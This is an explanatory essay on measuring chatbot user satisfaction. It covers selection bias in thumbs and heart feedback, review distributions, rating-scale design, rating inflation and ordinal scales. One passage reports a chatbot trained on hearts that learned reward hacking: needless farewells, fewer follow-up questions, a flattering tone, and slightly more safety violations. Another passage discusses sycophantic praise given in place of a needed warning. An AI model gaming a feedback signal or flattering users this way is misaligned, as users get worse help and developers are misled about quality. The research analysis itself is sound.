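Making the question more specific takes the least effort. In the happiness study, people's estimates of their average response correlated at 0.74 with their actual average, compared with 0.68 for the general statement. Specifying only the period did not help, as the statement about the past four weeks correlated at only 0.58. A survey could similarly ask "How good was the typical reply in this conversation?" instead of "How satisfied were you?" But people in the happiness study had spent four weeks rating their feelings, so they had past answers to recall. A chatbot user who has rated nothing may find the question about a typical reply harder to answer,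 so it may not work as well.

### The case for satisfying the person who remembers

Satisfaction during an experience may not be the right target, because the memory of an hour's conversation can last for years and influence what the person does next. *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks* studies a word-learning app for this reason. Learners who remember their lessons as pleasant are more likely to open the app again, and they need to keep using it to learn much from it.

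The pain studies partly support this argument. In the cold-water experiment, students almost always chose to repeat the trial they remembered as easier. Among the colonoscopy patients, 45% of those who ranked the procedure as the worst of eight unpleasant experiences came back, compared with 64% of those who ranked it as the least bad. Screening can prevent deaths from cancer, so a better memory could be worth a few extra minutes of mild discomfort. But the two groups of patients may have differed in other ways, and the difference in return rates was much smaller in the randomised comparison.

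In *More pain or less?*, Broome (1996) raises the moral question of whether a doctor should cause extra pain if the patient will then judge the whole episode less bad. Kahneman and colleagues regard their students' choice as a mistake. They doubt that anyone offered a towel after the first 60 seconds would have kept his hand in the water. On this view, remembered satisfaction should count when it leads people to something that benefits them, such as another screening, but a pleasant memory doesn't by itself justify the extra pain.

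Similarly, a chatbot's closing summary that helps the user find her bookings improves both the conversation and her memory of it, whereas praise in place of a needed warning improves only her memory and may bring her back to a service that gave her bad advice. The company profits from her return in both cases, so it can't tell from a high rating or a repeat visit which kind of ending it has trained the model to write.

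## Feedback that few users give, at moments they choose

Most chatbot users never press a thumbs button. The few who do may not be typical users, or may not react at typical moments. This selection bias can badly mislead a company that learns from their ratings, even if every rating is honest and accurate.

Suppose a chatbot sends 10,000 replies and 8,000 of them satisfy the user. Satisfied users press thumbs-up 1% of the time, and dissatisfied users, who have more reason to respond, press thumbs-down 4% of the time. The company receives 80 of each and concludes that half of its replies are good, although 80% are. More replies would make the company more certain of this estimate without correcting it.

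If $q$ is the share of replies that satisfy, and $r_+$ and $r_-$ are the shares of satisfied and dissatisfied users who react, then

$$\frac{\text{thumbs-up}}{\text{thumbs-down}} = \frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{r_+}{r_-}$$

In the example, satisfied users outnumber dissatisfied users 4 to 1 but are a quarter as likely to react, so the reactions split evenly. Only the ratio of the two reaction rates matters, so the split would still be even if 10% of satisfied users and 40% of dissatisfied users reacted.

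If the ratio is the same for every system, it doesn't change their ranking. A second chatbot that satisfies 90% of its users would get 69% thumbs-up, which understates satisfaction but is still above the first chatbot's 50%. The ranking can change when a reply influences who reacts. A third chatbot might satisfy only 75% of its users but apologise so warmly that just 2% of the dissatisfied ones press thumbs-down. It would get 60% thumbs-up, more than the first. The selection bias is then item-linked, and a system can learn to apologise instead of getting things right.

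### Why online reviews form a J

*The polarity of online reviews* (Schoenmueller, 2020) covers more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms. Most were at the top of the scale, some at the bottom and few in between, so a chart of them looks like the letter J. Customers mostly buy things they expect to like, which helps explain the five-star reviews but not the shortage of middling ones. When researchers had everyone in an experiment rate the same music CD, most ratings fell in the middle, although the CD's Amazon reviews formed a J.

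Brandes, Godes and Mayzlin (2019), in *What Drives Extremity Bias in Online Reviews?*, compare three explanations for the shortage of moderate reviews. Most experiences may be very good or very bad. People may also get more out of describing a wonderful or terrible hotel than an ordinary one. The third explanation, which they propose themselves, is that people with moderate experiences give up on reviewing sooner, because they forget or because other tasks come first.

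In their model, everyone who is still considering a review writes it with probability $r$ in each period, and those who don't write it drop the idea for good with probability $\varphi$. The share who ever write one is

$$\frac{r}{1-(1-r)(1-\varphi)}$$

Suppose $r$ is 10% for everyone, while $\varphi$ is 10% after an extreme experience and 50% after a moderate one. Then 53% of people with extreme experiences eventually write a review, compared with 18% of people with moderate ones, even though both groups are equally willing to write one at any given moment.

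Brandes and colleagues tested the idea with a European travel website, which randomly assigned customers to get a review reminder one, two, five or nine days after their trip. Among customers who had been home equally long, extreme reviews were 10% less common once the reminder had gone out. Their model predicts this if customers with moderate opinions had dropped out, and predicts the opposite under the other two explanations. Motivation probably matters too, because in an Airbnb experiment they describe, a $25 coupon for writing a review made reviews less extreme than a reminder alone did.

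Ratings also vary with the day of the week. Bayerl, Schoenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *The Weekend Effect in Online Reviews*, analysed about 400 million reviews on 33 platforms. In relative terms, the share of five-star ratings was 3% lower at weekends than on weekdays, and the share of one- to three-star ratings was 6% higher, mainly because different people write reviews at weekends. The effect is small, but a business can raise its average without improving anything by asking for reviews only on weekdays, as Bayerl and colleagues suggest.

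### Meta's experiment with hearts

Users of Meta's AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to attach a heart to it. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained the chatbot to earn more hearts. Users gave one to about 0.1% of its messages, most often in companionship chats, recommendations and personal writing. They often used a heart to close a pleasant conversation.

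The team first trained a reward model to predict whether a message would get a heart, using a million messages, 100,000 of them with hearts. Every message without a heart counted as a negative example, so the training data did not distinguish a user who liked a reply but did nothing from one who hated it.

To check the reward model, Han and colleagues had it score ten chatbot versions' replies to the same 10,000 prompts. They compared the average scores with the change in hearts when real users tried each version, and found a correlation of 0.95. The reward model was good at predicting hearts, but this doesn't show that hearts track satisfaction. Nobody had trained those ten versions to earn hearts, either, so none had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

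They then trained three versions of a new model with separate reward models for helpfulness, safety and hearts, varying only the weight on hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
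| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are so rare, a 28% rise means only about 280 more per million messages. The aggressive version would also output "bye" about 20,800 more times per million messages, or about 74 for each extra heart. The moderate version's gain is uncertain, with a confidence interval from about 1% to 19%.

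Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages mean little for Bradley-Terry scores. The aggressive version lost 0.25 points on average, and a reply scoring 0.25 lower should win about 44% of comparisons instead of 50%.

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Replies did not get longer. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The reward model distinguished poorly between accurate and inaccurate answers, so training on it could do little to improve accuracy.

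Training on hearts also penalised proper refusals, because users rarely give a heart to a chatbot that turns them down. Filtering such cases out of the training data with a safety classifier hardly helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this. Safety violations still rose slightly in both versions trained on hearts.

### How a closing note became a habit

A user leaving in a good mood says goodbye, the chatbot says goodbye back, and she puts a heart on its last message. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. The reward model received up to ten turns of the conversation, so in principle it could have learned that a goodbye is welcome only when the user is leaving. But the earlier chatbots probably said few goodbyes at the wrong time, so the model would have had little evidence that these annoy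 people.

During training, the language model drafted four replies to each prompt and learned from the one with the highest score. Farewells scored well, so they became more common, even when nobody was leaving. The aggressive version used "bye" four times as often as the baseline, although the word had only doubled the chance of a heart in the data. In one example, the trained chatbot answered a greeting by telling the user how nice it had been to chat. In another, a user typed gibberish and the chatbot said goodbye turn after turn.

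The same timing also reduced follow-up questions. Users tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation, and follow-up questions keep it going. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

Ending conversations early can even raise the share of messages that get a heart without making users any happier. Suppose the chatbot sends ten messages per conversation and 1% of conversations end with a heart, so that 0.1% of messages get one. If it cuts each conversation to eight messages, the rate rises by 25%, to 0.125%, even though the number of hearts per conversation stays the same. Counting hearts per user instead of per message would avoid this error.

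Han and colleagues defend using hearts on the grounds that users who give them are more likely to come back, without claiming that hearts measure satisfaction directly. When the share of a user's first-day messages with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the user's odds of still being active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The analysis controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but friendly or lonely people may give hearts and return whatever the replies are like. The correlation therefore doesn't show that training a chatbot to collect more hearts will bring more people back. Comparing return rates among the users randomly assigned to the three versions would be a much better test.

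### Four problems in Meta's character chatbots

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes another Meta team's work on chatbots that play characters created by users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict several user reactions, including thumbs, hearts and whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. The predictions for thumbs-up and for continuing agreed well with the team's main reward model, which was trained on annotators' comparisons. But the team concluded that such predictions were unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning, for four reasons.

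| Problem | What users do | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed feedback | Ignore an early clarifying question and react to the final answer | To prefer wordy answers to clarifying questions |
| Ending bias | React at the end, when thanks and good wishes are common | To prefer flattery and farewells |
| Unequal ratios across uses | Give a different mix of thumbs in romantic role-play than in image generation | To recognise the kind of conversation instead of judging the reply |
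| Spillover from earlier turns | React to how the conversation has gone so far | To judge earlier turns instead of the latest reply |

Delayed feedback and ending bias are the most directly harmful, because the chatbot controls whether it asks a question or says goodbye. Nie and colleagues note that ending bias reproduces the sycophancy problem that OpenAI identified in ChatGPT. Unequal ratios and spillover largely cancel out when a reward model compares replies to the same message, since the topic and earlier turns are identical.

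Feedback that users give only at moments they choose can make a reward model look better than it is. Meta's heart model correctly ranked a message with a heart above one without 85% of the time. The two messages usually came from different conversations, so some of this success may have come from recognising companionship chats, where hearts are common. Han and colleagues found that a model can learn to rank replies from separate thumbs-style labels, with only about 3% less accuracy than a model trained on pairs. But they made those labels by randomly dropping one reply from each pair that annotators had judged, which doesn't introduce the bias that arises when users choose which replies to rate.

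Feedback given mostly near the end of conversations would be skewed even if users were equally likely to react to good and bad replies. For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) paid 1,058 people to chat with an AI and privately note their reactions to its replies. Overall, 72% of the reactions were plainly positive, but the share rose from 67% early in a conversation to 79% late in it. A company that collected feedback only near the end would overestimate satisfaction by about seven points. Because participants reacted to each reply as it arrived, the extra weight that memory gives to endings does not explain the rise.

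Nie and colleagues still used predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. When they sampled several replies and picked the best for further training, they scored the replies with these predictions as well as the main reward model. This optimizes the flawed signals less strongly than reinforcement learning would. The two signals may also partly offset each other, since a goodbye that gets a thumbs-up rarely leads to another message.

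The team was also cautious because of what happened with version 12 of its chatbot. On prompts from users, the main reward model scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, yet the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. That reward model was trained on annotators' judgements, so the failure is an example of over-optimisation in general rather than evidence against thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The team now tries to keep such win rates below 65%.

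### Weighting the people who answer

A company that knew both reaction rates could easily correct the average with inverse-probability weighting, which counts each rating as the number of users it represents. In the opening example, each thumbs-up represents 100 satisfied users and each thumbs-down represents 25 dissatisfied ones. That gives 80 × 100 = 8,000 satisfied users and 80 × 25 = 2,000 dissatisfied ones, which recovers the true satisfaction rate of 80%.

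But the company can't see how many satisfied users stayed silent. It can estimate reaction rates only from things it observes, such as the topic, and has to assume that satisfied and dissatisfied users react equally often within each topic. If all 10,000 replies were about the same topic, every thumb would get the same weight and the estimate would stay at 50%.

A simpler option is to give more weight to people who rate often. Columbia Business School's *Why Online Reviews Are Mainly Positive* recommends this to review platforms, because frequent reviewers are less selective about what they review. This approach assumes that frequent raters share other users' tastes and needs, which is doubtful for a chatbot whose heaviest users may want companionship.

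### Adding what the thumbs can't reveal

Collecting more thumbs ratings doesn't solve the problem, because very different situations can produce the same counts. Each row of the table describes 10,000 replies that received 80 thumbs-up and 80 thumbs-down.

| Replies that satisfy | Satisfied users who react | Dissatisfied users who react |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 4% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 4% | 1% |

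Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, supply the missing information with Bayesian priors, which state how plausible different values are before anyone looks at the data. They assume, with wide margins, that about 7% of satisfied users react and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to do so. Taken alone, a ratio of 2.5 implies that 71% of users are satisfied when thumbs up and thumbs down are evenly split. Moving the ratio by one standard deviation in either direction gives 58% or 82%, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed ratio.

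They tested the method on chatbot replies that GPT-4 had already graded, 62.5% of them as good. They simulated the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, making dissatisfied users up to ten times as likely to react as satisfied ones, and varied the ratio by topic.

| Method | Estimated share of good replies |
|---|---|
| Plain average of the thumbs | 26% |
| Weighting by topic | 38% |
| Bayesian estimate with priors on reaction rates | 55% |

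The 95% interval around the Bayesian estimate ran from 38% to 72%. In 50 repeats of the simulation, the interval always contained the true value but was typically 40 points wide. That is narrow enough to show that the plain average is wrong, but far too wide to compare two versions of a chatbot. When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to react, the correction made the estimate worse, with an error of 12.5 points compared with 2.5 for the plain average.

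The priors also suited the simulation because the assumed 7% was exactly the average reaction rate of its satisfied users, which a real company wouldn't know. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that a company use its own thumbs to choose the centre of its priors, by assuming for this step that about half of its users are satisfied. In the simple formula above, this always gives an estimate of 50%, whatever the thumbs are. They argue that the margins are wide enough to allow for a wrong guess, but a company can't do much to correct one with only two counts.

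### Asking users at random

A company can instead ask users about randomly chosen replies. The resulting ratings are representative only if the users who answer are as satisfied as those who ignore the request.

The assumption can be somewhat wrong without ruining the estimate. If 30% of satisfied users and 40% of dissatisfied users answer, measured satisfaction is 75%, which is much closer to the true 80% than the 50% from voluntary thumbs ratings. Response rates of 3% and 4% would also give 75%. Persuading more people to answer therefore helps only if it brings the two rates closer together, and survey methodologists have found that the response rate is a weak guide to how biased a survey is. Survey requests should also go out at random times, since Bayerl and colleagues found that requests sent at weekends lead to more negative reviews.

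A small survey also makes the voluntary thumbs ratings more useful. Suppose 400 survey answers put satisfaction at 80%, with a standard error of two percentage points. The company can then estimate that about 8,000 users were satisfied and 2,000 were dissatisfied, so the 80 thumbs-up and 80 thumbs-down imply reaction rates of about 1% and 4%. It can apply these rates to topics with too few survey answers if it assumes that people react similarly across topics.

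Morandi and Viswanathan argue that such rates depend on the feedback buttons and therefore carry over to new versions of a chatbot. This assumption is least safe when the chatbot is trained on the reactions themselves. Meta's chatbot learned to say things that prompt hearts, which can raise the reaction rate among satisfied users without satisfying more users. A company that trains on thumbs or hearts would have to repeat the survey for each new version.

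### Using helpfulness as a constraint

Han and colleagues suggest rewarding a high heart score only if the same reply also has a high helpfulness score. This would leave the selection bias in place but limit how much it can raise the chatbot's reward. In their training, each reward model scored replies to its own set of prompts. On the prompts set aside for hearts, only the heart score counted, and nothing except the drift penalty discouraged a needless goodbye.

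Suppose a user says hello. One draft reply asks what she needs. It has a helpfulness score of 1.5 and a 0.1% chance of getting a heart. Another wishes her a wonderful day and says goodbye. It has a helpfulness score of 0.3 and a 0.2% chance of a heart. Ranking the drafts only by their chance of a heart would favor the second, but a minimum helpfulness score of 1.0 rules it out.

The method assumes that the helpfulness model can recognise bad replies that users reward with hearts. It can probably recognise a goodbye in answer to a greeting, but it is less likely to recognise subtle flattery, because the annotators whose choices trained it may like flattery too.

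### What unrepresentative complaints are good for

Feedback from unusual users at unusual moments can still point to real faults. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in chatbot replies and asked two models to improve them, with or without simulated user feedback. They also tried real complaints from conversations, leaving out those that reflected only personal taste.

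| | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, large model | 86% | 96% |
| Planted errors, small model | 43% | 78% |
| Real complaints, large model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, small model | 26% | 53% |

An AI grader judged whether each problem was fixed. It agreed well with people about the planted errors but only weakly about the real complaints, so the first two rows are more reliable. Don-Yehiya and colleagues then looked at real complaints that the large model had resolved only with the feedback. In just 34% of these cases, a second AI judge preferred the revision that resolved the complaint to the one made without feedback. A developer who discards user feedback as biased and relies on AI judges instead may therefore miss some of the faults that users report.

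Many faults go unreported even when users are already typing. In the conversations that Jin and colleagues collected, people's private notes contained about 1,000 instances of dissatisfaction, while their messages to the chatbot contained about 450. A developer can use complaints to find faults to fix, but needs the random survey to learn how many users each fault affects.

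## Rating scales and what a number or a star stands for

A survey of randomly chosen users can reach people who would never press a thumbs button, but they still have to choose from a set of answers. The range, labels and layout of those answers influence which one people choose, even when their opinion of the item stays the same.

### What people read into the options

In 1985, the psychologist Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked Germans how much television they watched each day. One group's options ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", and the other group's from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half hours". In the first group, 16% reported more than two and a half hours, compared with 38% in the second. People seem to assume that the middle of the range is typical and to place themselves in relation to it.

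The numbers on a scale can have a similar effect. In a 1991 experiment, Schwarz and other colleagues asked people how successful they had been in life, using two versions of an eleven-point scale with the same end labels but different numbers. When the points ran from 0 to 10, 34% chose a number from 0 to 5. When they ran from −5 to 5, only 13% chose the equivalent points, −5 to 0. A 0 can mean a lack of success, whereas −5 suggests outright failure.

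A thumbs-up or thumbs-down scale can't distinguish an adequate reply from an excellent one, but on an eleven-point scale, people are unsure how a 6 differs from a 7. Survey methodologists often recommend five to seven points with a label on each, because people then tend to answer more consistently. An odd number of points provides a midpoint, which people choose when they are undecided or in a hurry.

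If everyone sees the same scale, many of these effects shift all ratings together and leave the order of items intact. They do more harm when a company changes its scale or combines ratings from two products. A film service that moves from five stars to ten points can't simply double the old ratings.

### Five screens for the same 3,000 tweets

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, tested whether such effects reach the models trained on the answers. They randomly assigned each of 917 American annotators to one of five screen designs for labelling hate speech and offensive language. Under each design, three people labelled each of the same 3,000 tweets. The team then trained separate versions of BERT, a language model often used for classification, on the labels from each design, and tested every version on other tweets with labels from all five designs. The accuracy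 figures give equal weight to tweets with and without the label, so guessing would score 50%.

| Screen design | Labelled offensive | Labelled hateful | Model accuracy, offensive | Model accuracy, hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
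| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

The single screen, which Kern and colleagues suspect is the most common design because it needs the fewest clicks, produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Annotators could tick both boxes, but some may have ticked only one to save effort. Seeing the two categories together may also have made them focus too much on the difference between them. The hate speech button always came first on that screen, so button order may also have affected the results. When annotators went through all the tweets twice, they used each label less if it came in the second round, perhaps because they were tired.

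The differences in model accuracy were small, and no layout did best on both tasks. Accuracy can't show which layout is right, because the test labels also depend on the layout. Kern and colleagues therefore recommend using several layouts within a project, so that one layout's quirks don't affect all the data.

### People who favour the ends or the middle

Some people habitually choose the ends of a scale and others stay near the middle. These habits differ somewhat between cultures. In 1995, Chuansheng Chen and colleagues reported that students in Japan and Taiwan chose midpoints more often than students in the United States and Canada. The number of points on the scale can affect the difference. In a 1989 study of US Navy recruits, Harry Hui and Harry Triandis found that Hispanic recruits chose the extremes more often than other recruits on a five-point scale, but not on a ten-point one.

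People within one community also rate differently. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Less Can Be More*, examined 6,724 active users of the film site MovieLens, where the median rating is 3.5 stars. About 17% of them gave three stars or fewer to at most a tenth of the films they rated, while 3% did so for more than seven tenths. Part of this gap may be a real difference in enjoyment, since some people are better at picking films they will like.

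When a person tends to choose the ends of a rating scale, their ratings spread further apart but stay in the same order, and that person has more influence over an average.

| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| One person who uses the whole scale | 5 | 1 |
| Each of three people who stay near the middle | 3 | 4 |
| Average of all four | 3.50 | 3.25 |

Three of the four prefer B, but A has the higher average. That may be the right result if the first person cares much more than the others. The company can't tell, because her ratings would look the same if she just liked choosing 1s and 5s.

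### How five stars became normal

Standards can also drift over time. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), in *Reputation Inflation*, studied a large online labour market where employers rate freelancers. The average rating rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of contracts with a perfect score rose from 33% to 85%.

To test whether ratings rose because freelancers had improved, Filippas and colleagues trained a model on early reviews to predict the stars from the written comments, then applied it to later reviews. The comments became more favourable, but this accounted for less than half of the increase in stars over six years. For example, employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

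For ten months, the platform also asked employers for a private rating that no freelancer or other employer would see. About 15% said they would probably or definitely not hire the freelancer again, while fewer than 4% publicly gave three stars or less. Even among those who said they would definitely not hire the freelancer again, 28% publicly gave more than four stars.

The platform then began to show future employers averages of the private ratings. Scores started to rise at once, while the tone of the written comments changed little. Fear of retaliation doesn't explain the rise well, because freelancers generally couldn't tell who had given which score. Filippas and colleagues conclude that employers did not want to harm freelancers' prospects. Once most freelancers have five stars, a four can lead to someone losing work, so employers become more reluctant to give one, and as fours become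 rarer, each does even more harm.

Ratings also rose on the four other marketplaces in the study, where people rate other people or their property. Product reviews may not follow the same pattern. Filippas and colleagues cite research that found Amazon reviews became more negative over time. A thumbs-down for a chatbot doesn't harm anyone's career, so this mechanism gives little reason to expect chatbot ratings to drift upwards. But a ranking system that pools a marketplace's old and new ratings will favour sellers who joined after standards fell.

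### Words and waiting times instead of easy stars

Giving rating options more specific meanings can reduce inflation. *Interface Design to Mitigate Inflation in Recommender Systems* (Shahout, Peisakhovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomised trial on an online labour market that replaced numbers with mostly positive descriptions. An employer could then give a good but unexceptional freelancer a middling score and still use kind words. The new ratings were less inflated and more informative about quality, which the researchers judged by whether the same employer rehired the freelancer.

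Shahout and colleagues studied Piki, an app that plays 30-second music clips and requires users to choose "dislike", "like" or "super-like" before moving on to the next one. In February 2021, the app began unlocking these buttons after 3, 6 and 12 seconds respectively. The share of users who liked every song fell from about 10% to 3%. Other people's ratings of a song also became a better predictor of how a user would rate it.

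Some of the extra dislikes may reflect impatience, since "dislike" was now the quickest way to reach the next song. A randomised trial then varied the delay on the like button. When the button took nine seconds to unlock, users gave fewer likes but more super-likes, presumably because another three seconds seemed a short wait by then. The delays made ratings more informative but also changed what each button meant.

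### Order without distance

Averaging star ratings assumes that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, but the scale guarantees only that more stars are better.

Suppose film A gets ratings of 3 and 3, and film B gets 2 and 5. B has the higher average, 3.5 against 3. But if two stars means a wasted evening and three means a good one, the step between them should count for more than the other steps. Rescoring one to five stars as 0, 1, 4, 4.5 and 5 keeps them in order, but A now averages 4 and B averages 3.

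To see why the order reverses, write the difference between the averages as a sum over the four steps of the scale:

$$\bar{y}_B - \bar{y}_A = \sum_{k=1}^{4} g_k\,(S_{B,k} - S_{A,k})$$

Here $g_k$ is the size of the step from point $k$ to point $k+1$, and $S_{A,k}$ and $S_{B,k}$ are the shares of each film's ratings above point $k$.

| Step | A's ratings above it | B's ratings above it | Size if equal | Size after rescoring |
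|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 to 3 | 100% | 50% | 1 | 3 |
| 3 to 4 | 0% | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 to 5 | 0% | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |

A has a larger share of ratings at 3 stars or more, but B has a larger share at 4 or more and at 5. Which one has the higher average therefore depends on how much each additional star adds to the score. If B's share were at least as large as A's at every level, A could not have the higher average under any scoring that keeps the stars in order. A company can easily check whether one option is level or ahead at every level before it trusts a difference in average stars.

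### Bond and Lang's attack on average happiness

Economists have debated this problem mostly for surveys that ask people whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. In *The sad truth about happiness scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) argue that such answers almost never show which of two groups is happier on average.

Bond and Lang argue, in part, that people who give the same answer can differ in how happy they are. The "pretty happy" people in one country may be almost very happy, and those in another almost unhappy. Without further assumptions, group A is certain to be happier on average than group B only if nobody in A chooses the lowest answer, nobody in B chooses the highest, and the share of A choosing the highest is at least as large as the share of B choosing the middle. None of the comparisons they examined met these conditions.

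Researchers usually get round this by assuming that happiness follows a normal curve in each group. Suppose A has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, while B has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.2. A is happier on average. Now replace each person's happiness $h$ with $e^{ch}$, which keeps everyone in the same order but stretches the top of the scale. The group's mean becomes

$$e^{c\mu + c^2\sigma^2/2}$$

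With $c = 1$, that gives 1.82 for A and 2.05 for B, so B now ranks higher. The order reverses at any $c$ above 0.45. B gains because the new scale gives more weight to very happy people, and B has more of them. Similarly, a chatbot with uneven replies could overtake a consistent one if its best replies counted for much more. Such a reversal is impossible only when the groups have exactly equal spreads.

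Bond and Lang reversed standard results in nine areas of happiness research this way, including the effects of marriage, children and disability. Some reversals were easier than others. In American data, happiness fell slightly as national income rose. Stretching the bottom of the scale with a strength of 0.68 removed this link, but producing a statistically significant positive link required a strength of 2.25.

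They also tested the hypothesis that different groups use the answers in the same way, which can be tested with four or more options if happiness follows a normal curve or a similar one. They rejected that hypothesis in every test. Two countries' averages may therefore differ because people have different standards for calling themselves happy.

### How far people's scales really bend

One reply is to compare medians instead of means. *Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification* (2019) points out that rescoring a scale doesn't change which of two groups has the higher median, as long as the points stay in order. Medians work less well when ratings are inflated. When 85% of contracts get five stars, most freelancers have a median of five. The median also doesn't reflect rare disasters, which matter a great deal for a chatbot that gives medical advice.

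Other replies use evidence about how people choose their answers and what they do later. People tend to decide faster when their feelings are far from the boundary between two options, so response times could help show how feelings differ among people who give the same answer. The likelihood that people later leave also changes almost linearly with their satisfaction with their jobs, housing and health, as one would expect if the steps on the scale were roughly equal.

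Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, measured the steps more directly by asking people in the United States and Britain to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then arrange the eleven numbers on a line so that the distances matched how they had used the scale. Kaiser and Lepinteur scored each arrangement from 0, if all the steps were equal, to 1, if a single step took up the whole line. The average score was 0.17, and three other methods gave similar results.

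On that measure, rescoring the film ratings as 0, 1, 4, 4.5 and 5 gives 0.48, which is far more uneven than the average person's scale. But a gentler rescoring, to 1, 2.09, 3.55, 4.27 and 5, is enough to make the two films tie, and it gives 0.17, the same as the average person's scale. An ordinary amount of unevenness could therefore erase B's half-star lead if most people's scales were uneven in that direction. The survey found that individual differences were largely idiosyncratic, so they should partly cancel out when many people rate a film.

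Kaiser and Lepinteur then reproduced 73 economics papers on wellbeing. A plausible rescoring could reverse the direction of about 25% of the results, and an unrestricted one about 60%. Precise estimates were much less likely to reverse. Kaiser and Vendrik had also responded to Bond and Lang in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* (2020). Their later work traced reversals to effects that differ along the scale, as with the two films.

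Bond and Lang are therefore right that ordered answers can't prove a difference in averages, but most published results would still hold given how unevenly people use the scale. Effect sizes are less certain. For example, the estimated income needed to offset unemployment varied substantially under plausible rescorings. A developer who uses average ratings to decide how much accuracy to trade for friendliness has the same problem, even if users clearly like both.

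### When harsh and lenient people judge different items

When different people judge different items, differences in their standards matter more than unequal steps between points on the scale. For example, harsh viewers might rate every film one star below its underlying value, while lenient viewers rate every film one star above it.

| | Film A | Film B |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying value | 4.0 | 3.5 |
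| Share of ratings from harsh viewers | 80% | 20% |
| Average rating | 3.4 | 4.1 |

A is half a star better than B, but B's average rating is 0.7 stars higher. Leniency is a bias of individual respondents, but here it is linked to the item, so collecting more ratings from the same mix of viewers won't remove it.

The same thing can happen to a reward model trained to predict raw scores. If strict specialists rate legal answers and generous crowd workers rate small talk, the model may learn that citations lower a score. It could then give a lower score to a reply with citations, even when the replies being compared answer the same prompt.

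If respondents are assigned at random, their standards average out as ratings accumulate, but new items have few ratings. On Piki, where users can't choose their songs, Shahout and colleagues predicted each rating from the user's ratings of other songs and other users' ratings of the same song. After the app introduced the delays, a user average one standard deviation higher went with a rating 0.28 higher, compared with 0.11 for the song's average. Even with about 16 ratings averaged per song, the score depended more on who had rated the song than on how others had rated it. In the later randomised trial, the user's average and the song's average mattered about equally.

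These figures reflect more than leniency. Some people enjoy more kinds of music than others, and taste in music varies so much that one listener's opinion is a weak guide to another's. Songs also scored higher when Piki chose them to suit a user's taste than when it chose them at random. A recommender that doesn't correct for this will overrate songs it has shown mostly to likely fans.

### Centring, thresholds and thumbs

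The simplest correction for differences in leniency is centring, which subtracts each annotator's average from their ratings. It works if all annotators have judged replies of similar quality. Suppose one annotator gets replies worth 4 and 5, another gets replies worth 1 and 2, and both rate them accurately. After centring, each has one reply at −0.5 and one at +0.5, so a reply worth 2 outranks a reply worth 4. To avoid this, a developer can have all annotators judge some of the same replies and use those ratings to estimate each annotator's leniency.

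Centring also leaves other differences between users in place. Sun and colleagues tested a recommender that already adjusted for each user's average and made predictions from the ratings of similar users. When they trained it separately on users who gave three stars or fewer to more than 30% of films, the share of good recommendations in its top eight for those users rose from 27% to 32%. The more generous users gained nothing from a separate model. Matrix factorisation, the four-number design described earlier, mostly got slightly worse when trained on the smaller groups. A method that represents users well may therefore serve harsh raters better when trained on everyone's data than on theirs alone.

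A more flexible correction gives each person her own thresholds between ratings. A viewer who values a film at 3.0 gives it four stars if her threshold between three and four stars is at 2.8, and three stars if it is at 3.2. A statistical model can estimate the films' values and everyone's thresholds together. *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) describes an extension for people who use only a few favourite numbers. But a five-star scale has four thresholds per person, which is a lot to estimate from a handful of ratings. The distances between the films' values still depend on the assumed distribution, as Bond and Lang warn.

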